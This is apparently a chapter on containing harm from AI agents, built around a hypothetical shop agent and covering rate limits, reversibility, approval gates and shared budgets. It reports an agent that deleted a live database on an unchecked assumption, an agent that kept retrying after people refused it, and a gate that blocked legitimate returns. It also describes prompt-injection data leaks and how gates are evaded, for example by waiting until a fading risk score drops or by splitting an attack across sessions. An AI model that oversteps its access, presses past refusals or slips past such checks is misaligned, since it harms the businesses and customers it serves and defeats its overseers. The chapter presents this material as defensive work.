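The shop can also use the loss formula to choose a rate limit. If M is the most the shop is willing to lose before someone stops the agent, b + rT must be no more than M divided by h. If M is $20,000, the worst email would lose the shop $500 and detection takes six hours, the agent may send at most 40 emails before it is stopped. A capacity of 10 emails and a refill rate of 5 an hour would stay within that limit. If this is too slow for the shop's normal correspondence, the shop has to detect problems sooner, make the worst email less harmful or accept a larger loss.

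If h is larger than M, even one email is too many, so no setting of b and r is low enough. A rate limit only helps when harm takes many calls. When one call is enough, the shop has to make that call less powerful, for example by letting the agent send only approved messages, or require a person to approve it. If the shop does neither, the agent should not have the tool.

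## Requiring that actions can be undone

When a single call can do more harm than the shop can accept, lowering the rate limit doesn't help. The shop could allow such a call only if someone can undo it afterward. This can greatly reduce the lasting harm from a bad change to the website. It helps much less with an email, and it doesn't reduce harm that happens before the undo.

### Conditions for exact restoration

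An undo command may not bring everything back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly:

1. Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full.
2. Whoever has to undo the change already has the authority to write that state back, without needing another person's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

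Suppose the agent mistakenly changes the price of a $90 lamp to $9. The release pipeline has saved the previous version of the page and staff can restore it, so the first two conditions hold. If staff do this before anyone sees the page, the restoration is exact. If 40 customers have already ordered the lamp, staff can still restore the page, but the shop has to honor or cancel the orders.

The first condition is not enough without the second. A log might contain everything the agent deleted, but nobody on duty can use it to restore the data without permission to write to the database.

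### Restoration, compensation and delay

*Restoration* puts the earlier state back. *Compensation* is a second action that makes up for the first without exactly restoring the earlier state, such as giving a voucher to a customer whose order the shop canceled. *Delay* postpones an action's effect, so for a while there is nothing to repair.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) examines what happens when a user changes an instruction partway through a task. If the agent has already done something that conflicts with the new instruction, it can reverse a restorable action exactly, usually with little loss. Compensating for an action always involves some loss, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to follow the new instruction in full. This result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it usefully shows that a better model can't remove these losses once the agent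 has acted. Better tools can reduce them, for example by leaving irreversible steps until last.

Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat it as irreversible because the recipient has already read it. A correction works well for a wrong delivery date but not for an email that gives a customer's home address to a violent former partner. The shop has to plan for the worst email, so it is safer to treat sent emails as irreversible.

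Compensation can also fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that compensation is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. For instance, the shop agent can pay a refund, but it can't charge a customer's card to get the money back.

Delaying an action's effects avoids these problems until the delay ends. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back external effects, such as messages, until it has checked the whole task, and discards them if the check fails. If the shop held every email for an hour, staff could delete a bad one before it reached the customer. After that, they could only try to make up for it.

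### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. Applied to the shop, the classes look like this:

| Class | What recovery requires | Shop example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changed | Reading an order record | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | `deploy` to a private test copy of the website, after saving the old version | Act, then notify someone |
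| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited and known cost | Buying a replacement lamp from a merchant that accepts cancellations for $10 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `refund` to the wrong customer, who has to agree to pay it back | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | `send_email` to a customer; `deploy` to the live website | Never act alone |

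A call takes the class of its most serious possible effect, and an unfamiliar call counts as R4. `deploy` to the live website is R4 because it accepts any code, including code that deletes the customer database. A rule can move some calls to a lower class, but it should match a narrow, safe form of the call instead of just checking for dangerous words. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data.

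The classes don't measure how bad an action is. A thank-you email is R4 and harmless, while an R2 purchase could be very expensive. Under the suggested rules, the shop agent would need a person's authorization to send even the thank-you email, which would make the agent nearly useless for customer support. The shop would need an exception for messages whose worst case it knows, such as standard texts that staff have approved.

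### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi used AI assistance to draft a registry that classifies 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing, and 115 in R4, the least reversible class. R4 therefore contains more than half of the 203 tools that change anything. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool.

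Sufi then rated 148 of the tools as a check on the registry. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher, meaning less reversible, and 6 were lower. This is weak evidence for or against the registry's accuracy, because Sufi helped write the paper and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. But some of the disagreements came from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, and two careful reviewers at the shop could disagree for the same reasons.

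The researchers also applied a gate based on the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. Once an agent had read any data, the gate classified every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination was on an approved list. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the attack to a particular action in 29 of them. The gate would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule requiring approval before every change would have covered 18. The gate would have covered the other 11 only because it treated fetching a web page as a possible leak.

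In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have made 1,904 approval requests, about 1.6 per run and only nine more than the simpler rule. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally completed its task, 119 would have finished without a request. The 29 out of 29 figure measures only how often the gate would have asked for approval, since a person could still have approved the action and let the attack proceed. The researchers did not rerun the agents or test any people, and they say their results don't show that the system reduces harm in real use.

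### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, kept its live database with a hosting company called Railway. In April 2026, PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026), the agent ran into a mismatch between credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the live database. The agent had assumed, without checking, that the volume belonged only to staging, the company's test environment.

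Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a token on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the account. Railway also offers tokens for a single project, but Abdelwahab concedes that its website didn't make the choice obvious. With that token, the agent needed only one `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface for programs, to remove the data. Deletions through the API took effect immediately, whereas someone deleting the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo it.

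The deletion also appeared to have deleted the backups. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said they were on the same volume as the live data and that the newest usable copy was three months old. Railway had separate disaster-recovery copies at another site, but its interface showed the backups as unavailable. On April 27, two days after posting about the loss, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete.

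The offsite copies preserved the earlier state, but PocketOS could not restore it without Railway's help. Under the three conditions, the deletion was therefore R3 at best for PocketOS, even though all the data came back. Before the data was restored, Crane had spent hours helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, and the recovery did not make up for that lost time.

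Railway's *Changelog #0288* announces that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours too. Railway also delays deletion of the backups. This is a good change because it protects customers who have unknowingly given an agent too much access. It works only if the agent can't end the delay early, so the agent's token should not include permission to erase data permanently. Abdelwahab claims that an agent can't "go rogue" through Railway's own connection for agents because the set of tools is fixed. This is less convincing, since the shop agent also has a fixed set of tools and can still do harm with them.

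### Backups that nobody has tested

In October 2026, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start the following month. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that a human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. The newspaper Aftonbladet had first reported that the production company let an AI agent into the server and that the agent deleted the series. *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) repeated the newspaper's figure of hundreds of lost working days and noted that the AI claim was disputed.

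The loss was serious because a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the series again, but TV4 had to postpone it until 2027. Nobody can be sure that a backup meets the first condition until someone has restored data from it. The shop should therefore try a full restoration before it trusts a backup enough to let the agent delete anything.

The following month, Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, but the professor recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service.

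*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the outcome was clear, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved a permanent loss. People probably report bad losses more often than minor ones, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

### The undo window and the detection time

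An undo usually has a deadline, such as Railway's 48 hours. Someone has to notice the problem and start the undo before then.

Suppose that at 6 p.m. on Friday the shop agent deletes the photographs customers sent with old complaints, and nobody notices until staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A 48-hour window for undoing the deletion would have closed on Sunday evening. A 72-hour window would have left nine hours to spare, but it would be too short over a long holiday weekend. The shop could instead keep the window open until a member of staff has looked at the list of pending deletions.

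Most people notice lost files quickly. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether and when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later, and 8% never noticed, typically because the agent had silently leaked a password or key. A longer window for undoing actions would not have helped those who never noticed, and undoing an action cannot make a leaked password secret again.

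A delay can also make a problem harder to detect. When the shop holds an email for an hour, customers see nothing to complain about, so the delay helps only if someone reads the waiting emails. By contrast, when Railway hides a deleted volume, the customer's software stops working immediately, so people complain while the data is still recoverable.

Even a perfect undo doesn't reverse the harm done before it. The shop gets about 500 orders an hour if 3% of its 16,700 hourly visitors buy something. If the agent breaks the checkout page and staff take six hours to notice, the shop loses up to 3,000 orders, and restoring the page doesn't bring them back. If the pipeline had shown the change to only 1% of visitors during those six hours, the shop would have lost about 30. The shop therefore needs both an undo, to limit how long the harm lasts, and a staged release, to limit how much harm occurs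 in the meantime.

Staff should also practice the undo beforehand, so that they don't make the damage worse as Knight Capital's technicians did.

### Undoing an action without erasing later work

The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more legitimate work people do on top of it. If the agent damages the order database at noon and staff restore last night's copy, they also erase all of that morning's orders.

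Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on small files. After the agent edited a file, someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased that person's work in all four versions of the test. A *three-way merge*, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the person had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

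Databases had the same problem. In one test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table undid the agent's action but also destroyed the new row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that compared the two would have passed. A test of an undo should therefore check both that the mistake is gone and that later work survives.

### How transaction systems for agents undo work

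Several systems try to undo an agent's work automatically. Many adapt the *saga*, a database method from 1987 that divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensation, an action that undoes it. Suppose the shop agent reserves a replacement lamp, books a courier and then tries to refund the original delivery fee. If the refund fails, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, cancelling the courier and then releasing the lamp.

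*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that work this way. In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensations while planning the task. In STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services, an undo agent keeps a stack of completed actions. The system keeps or reverses these actions based on a score for how serious the fault is. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on the model to find the right compensation and fill in its details, since the model may get either wrong.

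Sagas leave a serious gap for permitted actions because they were designed for jobs that fail partway through. When an agent refunds a customer whose lamp is intact, the payment service reports success, so nothing triggers the compensation until someone finds the mistake.

Kang and colleagues' own system, POLAR, looks for an undo before the agent acts. It works as follows:

1. A person writes a table of ways to reverse each tool call and gives each a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal scores near 1, compensation scores less, and an irreversible effect scores 0.
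2. When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR looks for steps that would reverse them in the current state.
3. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step.
4. If there is no complete sequence, or the score is below 0.80, POLAR refuses the calls.

The researchers tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. For four of the six models, POLAR raised the airline task reward, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.11 to 0.18. Overall, it raised the reward in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business, and a simplified version of SagaLLM's method raised it in 7.

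Results for the simulated shop were mostly bad. The reward for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked 150 attempts by that model to process a return, because returns have effects outside the system. Customers probably wanted many of those returns, so a rule that forbids every irreversible action can stop a support agent from doing its job.

Even the airline results may have little to do with the search for an undo. In the same set of tests, a version of POLAR that refused almost every change gained 0.087, while the full version gained 0.080. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm a system prevents.

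The evidence is better for files, where a system can save the earlier state. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes stayed separate, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from users with it.

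Undoing an action may also require correcting the agent's own notes. Suppose the agent pays a refund because a faulty lookup showed that the order was eligible. Even if the customer returns the money, the agent may pay again if its notes still list the order as eligible. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that traces everything an agent derived from a false record and withdraws it. If the agent has already paid a refund, the system can only record that the money has gone.

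Erasing too much memory causes the opposite problem. If staff reset the agent to a point before it paid a refund, it may pay the refund again because it has no record of the first payment. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, lists duplicate payments and messages among the main failures of recovery. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to roll back.

### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

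If an action can't be undone, the business running the agent can require a person to approve it first. This is practical only if such actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible. Claude classified the sample, which consisted of 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from businesses and developers using Anthropic's models.

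The 0.8% figure is useful but rough. Anthropic looked at each call separately, so it could not see harm that builds up over a sequence of calls, and it often couldn't tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents read and edit files many times in a single task. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. The shop agent sends these all day, so its share of irreversible actions would be far higher.

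Many experienced users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they were still paying attention. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action. That is reasonable for file edits, which a user can reverse after interrupting. The argument is weaker for irreversible calls such as the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, because an interruption comes too late.

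It is harder to establish whether people who approve many requests still read them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. Zhong and colleagues also describe users who approve everything blindly. Two experiments measured people's decisions directly, but each person made only 12 or 18 decisions, so the experiments can't show what happens after months of use.

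Even over such short periods, people approved many actions they should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The 34 who decided on all 18 actions one by one spent about eight seconds on each decision and blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. Twelve of them let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

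Asking people less often didn't make them more careful. Another group set standing rules first and saw about 11 requests on average instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Nothing real was at stake in either group, so people might be more careful with their own files.

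Better prompts probably help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of approval request:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
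| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organized around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows is small enough to be due to chance. A request could also state whether anyone can undo the action, and until when, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends.

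Even with the best of these prompts, people approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests. If an agent made five such requests and each independently had that chance of approval, the chance that at least one would be approved is 75%. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach. The gate should therefore limit repeated requests as well as repeated actions, and stop the agent after a few refusals.

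Careful approval also takes time. If the shop agent sends 200 emails a day and each takes 33 seconds to review, someone spends almost two hours a day approving emails. If 180 of them use standard texts that staff have already approved, only the other 20 need review, which takes 11 minutes. The shop still needs a rate limit on those 20, because the reviewer will sometimes approve a bad one.

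## Making limits hold across sequences, sessions and several agents

A person who approves emails one at a time can miss harm that two calls cause together. Suppose the shop agent is allowed to read order records and to email customers. It opens the records of 300 customers, then emails their names and addresses to one customer. The agent has disclosed the records without making a forbidden call. A rate limit on emails doesn't help, because the agent sent only one.

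### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named the best-known case, in which an agent has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An attacker can plant an instruction in the text, and the agent may fetch the data and send it to the attacker. The shop agent has all three, through its order records, customers' messages and `send_email`. `deploy` gives it another way to send information out, since a release could publish the records on the website.

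Willison advises removing one of the three ingredients instead of relying on a filter. An attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through, even if the filter catches 95% of them, as vendors often advertise. The easiest ingredient to remove is usually the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI took this approach in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits the network requests ChatGPT can make.

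The shop can't remove `send_email` from a support agent, but it can limit which private data the agent can read. If the agent can open only the orders of the customer it is answering, and can email only that customer, a planted instruction can't make it send anyone else's data. The harness also has to clear the model's input before the next customer, or the input will still contain the previous customer's address.

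A series of permitted steps can also leak data that no single step could. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude to leak a user's name, home city and employer through a sequence of page visits, each of which Anthropic's rules allowed. Anthropic has since tightened the rules on which links Claude may follow.

Better models and monitors reduce the danger. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that none of 720 planted instructions succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode, where software, rather than the user, decides whether to allow each action. This is good evidence about attacks like those tested, but it doesn't rule out a success rate of around 0.4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and still prefers to keep dangerous data and tools away from agents.

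*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves with a small example that checking components one at a time gives no guarantee about the system they form. In the example, a harmful outcome requires two capabilities and two agents have one each, so they can cause the outcome together but not alone. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) applies the same reasoning to skills, which are packages of abilities that users add to an agent. Someone who examines two skills separately never sees the sequences that become possible once an agent has both.

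### Forbidding combinations

A gate can check for combinations of calls if it records earlier ones. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sorts tools into classes of action, such as reading, writing and sending outside the company. The gate records which classes the agent has used in the session and refuses any call that would complete a forbidden pair. If "read" and "send outside" are a forbidden pair, an agent that has read a file can't send anything outside for the rest of the session.

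If a harmful outcome requires both actions in a forbidden pair, the gate prevents it. When the agent attempts the later action, the gate has already recorded the earlier one, so it blocks the attempt.

The theorem has three conditions. For every harmful outcome, the list must contain at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gate must admit calls one at a time, since two calls that arrive together could otherwise both pass, as parallel refunds can. The list must also stay fixed during the session. Some leaks avoid every forbidden pair, for example when an agent copies confidential data into an ordinary document and then sends the document through an internal channel. Muruaga handles these by forbidding certain sequences of three or more actions, which someone also has to list.

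Muruaga tested the gate on the public benchmarks InjecAgent, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. In the AgentDojo test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so those results don't depend on whether the attack would have led the model to make the call itself.

| Benchmark and attack | Success without the gate | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
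| InjecAgent, stealing data, with one pair missing from the list | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, one directly harmful action | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |

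The missing pair shows how much the defence depends on its list of forbidden combinations. Most of the single harmful actions got through because they don't need a second action to combine with. In the AgentDojo test, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same class of action as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event, and four used a pair that Muruaga had left off the list. The stealthy attacks that got through on Agent Security Bench used two types of tool that were wrongly classed in the test as writing data instead of sending it outside.

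The gate also blocked legitimate work. Agents completed 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks when the gate refused every call that needed approval, and 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person approved those calls.

The shop would lose far more if it used classes this broad. Its agent looks up an order before almost every reply, so forbidding "read a record, then send an email" would block almost every reply. Muruaga lets a declared task lift the ban on particular pairs, but the shop would have to lift the ban that protects its customers. Narrower classes would work better. The shop could separate "read this customer's order" from "read another customer's order" and forbid email only after the latter, which the gate can check by comparing customer numbers.

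### Writing down the permitted order

The shop could instead list the sequences it allows. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a Google system that does this with regular expressions, the compact patterns that programmers use to search text. The pattern describes a sequence of tool calls, and the gate refuses any call that doesn't continue it. Sapien's version can also store the result of a call and check later calls against it. In a simplified form of its notation, a pattern for the shop agent might be:

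`read_message@m . read_order(m)@o . (refund(o) + send_email(o))`

The dots mean "then", the plus sign means "or", and `@m` and `@o` store the message and the order. The agent has to read a message, open the order it concerns, and then either refund that order or email the customer who placed it. Opening 300 orders doesn't fit the pattern. Other symbols allow a step to repeat or two subtasks to proceed side by side.

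Sapien is meant for general assistants, whose tasks aren't known in advance, so a language model writes the pattern for each task. The model writes the first pattern using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the first pattern only allows the agent to fetch the list, and the model writes the rest from what the list contains. Ordinary code can't check some conditions, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, so Sapien uses a model to answer a narrow yes-or-no question about each one. If planted text causes that model to answer wrongly, the other restrictions still apply.

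Tiffany and colleagues tested the patterns under harsh assumptions. The attacker fully controls the agent, every yes-or-no question gets the answer the attacker wants, and any part of a pattern written from attacker-controlled text allows everything. An attack counts as excluded only if the pattern permits no sequence of calls that achieves its goal. To decide this, the researchers checked whether the pattern allowed the tools the attack needed, replayed known attacks, had another agent search for a way through, and judged the remaining cases by hand. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task:

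| Benchmark | Attacks per model | Excluded by Sapien | Excluded by a tool list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 62.5–85.0% | 22.5–35.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 64.6% | 32.4% |

The Toolathlon results are a better guide to harm from permitted actions than the AgentDojo results, because the researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks to misuse the tools and data the task requires. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't, so even a tool list excludes them. Sapien excluded about twice as many of the Toolathlon attacks as a tool list did, but roughly a third still got through on the full set. In 84% of those, the harm depended on meaning, usually the meaning of content the agent produced, such as a false statement in a file it was supposed to write. The shop has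 the same problem when an email goes to the right customer but contains a false statement.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. They finished 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, depending on the model. In the 20-task Toolathlon test, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without any policy. On the full set, the success rate was within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien instead of 548, mostly because of the time spent writing patterns.

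Sapien assumes that the person making the request is honest. The shop agent's requests come from customers, so the shop should write one fixed pattern instead of having a model derive it from each message. But the pattern would apply to each message separately, so if it allows one refund per message, a thousand messages can still lead to a thousand refunds.

### Clearing the record between sessions

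A *session* is one run of an agent on one task. Many gates start each session with an empty record, so an agent could save 300 customers' addresses to its notes in one session and email the notes in the next. If the gate doesn't treat opening the notes as reading customer data, neither session contains a forbidden pair. Muruaga's tests included an attack split across sessions like this, and the gate allowed it, as Muruaga had expected.

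*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia et al., 2026) studies agents that run unattended for many rounds, finding work, doing it and saving notes for the next round. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of getting past a defense, the chance that at least one of 14 attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.51.

Real attempts are often not independent, because a fixed filter that blocks a message once will block it every time. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, attacks succeeded in 2.9% of runs with 5 rounds and 6.2% of runs with 10, but no more often in runs with 20. The calculation is more realistic for an attacker who rewords each attempt. If every new attempt has at least a 5% chance of success, regardless of earlier results, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is at least 51%.

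The gate could carry a risk score from one round to the next and block sensitive actions while the score is high. But if the score fades over time, an attacker can wait until it is low enough. Suppose an attack raises the score to 0.8, each quiet round multiplies it by 0.7, and the gate blocks sensitive actions at 0.5 or above. The score is 0.56 after one quiet round and 0.39 after two, so the gate then allows sensitive actions again. Wu and colleagues found that, with these settings, attacks never succeeded after one quiet round but succeeded 97% of the time after two. When the score stayed at 0.8, the gate blocked every attack, even after four quiet rounds.

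If the score can never fall, an attacker can disable the agent by raising it. When Wu and colleagues staged attacks meant only to raise the score, the agent never finished all its work. At the shop, one malicious message could shut down support for every customer. Someone therefore needs the authority to lower the score after investigating, but they haven't yet built a secure way to do this.

The shop should also keep the gate's record separate from the agent's memory. Clearing the model's input between customers protects their data, but if the shop also cleared the gate's record, an attacker's earlier actions would no longer count towards the limits.

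### A bound that doesn't grow with time

Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, keeps its safety records across rounds. It checks where new work came from, carries the risk score forward, detects tampering with the agent's notes, has a model judge each round's outcome, and stops the agent when a counter reaches its limit. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is at most

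B + m − 1 + m/δ

however many rounds the agent runs. "Unauthorized" means that the operator would not have approved the action, whether or not the permission rules allow it. The symbols are:

- B is the counter's limit. The counter rises when an irreversible action breaks the permission rules or when LoopHarness links one to evidence of an attack. LoopHarness reads the record of what ran, so the action has already happened by then.
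- m is the largest number of irreversible actions that can run in one round.
- δ is a minimum detection probability. Whenever a round contains an unauthorized action that passed the permission rules, the judging model must detect it with at least this probability. Any detection stops the agent.

The term B + m − 1 bounds the number of unauthorized actions that break the rules. The counter is at most B − 1 at the last check before it reaches its limit, and at most m more actions can run before the next check. This bound depends only on rules and counting, so it holds even if the judging model is useless.

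The m/δ term covers unauthorized actions that pass the rules. If the judge catches the agent with probability at least δ in each round containing such an action, there are at most 1/δ such rounds on average, including the one in which the judge catches it. Each round contains at most m actions, which gives the m/δ.

With B = 3, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 + 4 = 8 actions. It rises to 24 if δ is 0.1 and to 204 if δ is 0.01.

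Permitted actions pass the rules by definition, so for them the bound depends entirely on m/δ, and therefore on a model's ability to recognize which ones are unwanted. The minimum δ also has to hold in every situation. If an unjustified refund leaves the same record as a justified one, the judge can flag it only as often as it wrongly flags justified refunds. A judge that never raised a false alarm would then have a δ of 0, and there would be no bound.

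Wu and colleagues stress-tested this assumption with 18 variations of an attack. In the worst variation, LoopHarness countered 50.8% of attempts, or 39.2% when the judge was the same model as the agent. None of the attacks achieved its final goal. The researchers caution that these rates don't measure δ, because they cover all attempted attacks, not only those that pass the permission rules.

The bound also applies to the number of actions, regardless of their size. Eight unjustified refunds of $60 cost the shop $480, while eight refunds of the $2,400 dining table cost $19,200. A release that deletes the customer database counts as one action. The shop therefore still needs limits on what each action can do. Since the bound is an average, an individual run may exceed it.

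In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues ran 1,000 attacks on each setup, using five kinds of attack on each of 200 simulated tasks. The final action in each attack looked normal, and the evidence against it was elsewhere. For example, a rejected request might return with an authorization issued before the rejection. Attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time against LoopHarness and 88.4% to 97.6% of the time against the other setups. On harmless versions of the tasks, agents completed 96.9% with LoopHarness and 97.4% with no defense.

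The researchers built each kind of attack to break a rule that one part of LoopHarness checks. When they removed that part, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time. The experiment therefore confirms that the rules work and that each part is necessary, but the 0.1% figure provides little evidence about attacks for which nobody has written a rule. The researchers also tested only one combination of models.

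### One budget for several agents

A limit that works for one agent can fail when the shop runs several. If 12 support agents can each refund up to $2,000 a day, together they can refund $24,000. With one shared counter, the $2,000 cap applies to their combined refunds, however many agents there are.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents can't protect a shared budget by each checking only its own spending. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 and pass their own checks, yet together spend 12. Checking each other's work more carefully doesn't help if no agent has the total. The paper's two solutions are a single ledger that checks the total before each payment goes through, or separate quotas that add up to the budget.

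With quotas, agents don't have to consult a shared counter, but money allotted to agents that don't need it goes unused. If the shop divides $2,000 equally among its 12 agents, each gets about $167 and has to refuse a $180 refund even if the other 11 have spent nothing. *Agent Contracts* reduces this problem by keeping 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve and returning an agent's unused share to a common pool when it finishes. With a 10% reserve, each shop agent would start with $150, and $200 would be available for larger refunds.

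### Passing a budget to another agent

Agents can also hand work to other agents, which may hand it on again. Each agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives to other agents must not exceed the budget it received. Suppose a lead agent has $2,000, spends $500 itself and gives three sub-agents $500 each. The sub-agents can divide their shares further, but the whole group can't spend more than $2,000.

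*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by induction. An agent that delegates nothing stays within its own budget. If every sub-agent's branch of the tree stays within the budget it received, the parent's branch stays within its own budget too, because the parent gave away no more than it had left. Retrying a failed task draws on the same budget as the first attempt. If someone draws up the tree in advance, a program can check every budget split before any agent runs.

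*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that lost confirmations remain a danger even when budgets are divided correctly. If a sub-agent with $200 for a refund stops answering, the lead agent must keep that money reserved, as the gate does for a single payment, instead of giving it to another sub-agent.

Permissions should narrow as agents delegate. In Muruaga's system, a sub-agent gets only the permissions that both its parent and its own role allow, and it inherits every forbidden combination. Whatever its parent has already used also counts against its budget. Muruaga proves that no agent in a delegation chain can do more than the agent above it. The proof covers only one chain at a time, so several sub-agents of the same parent still need a shared counter. They also need a shared log of earlier calls, or one could read the customer records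 and pass them to another that sends the email.

### Permissions that combine across an organization

Agents can influence each other even when nobody has set them up to work together. Suppose the shop agent can refund up to $200 and writes notes on each complaint, and a second agent approves larger refunds after reading those notes. The shop agent can't approve a $600 refund, but it can write notes that lead the second agent to do so. Reviewing each agent's permissions separately would probably miss this.

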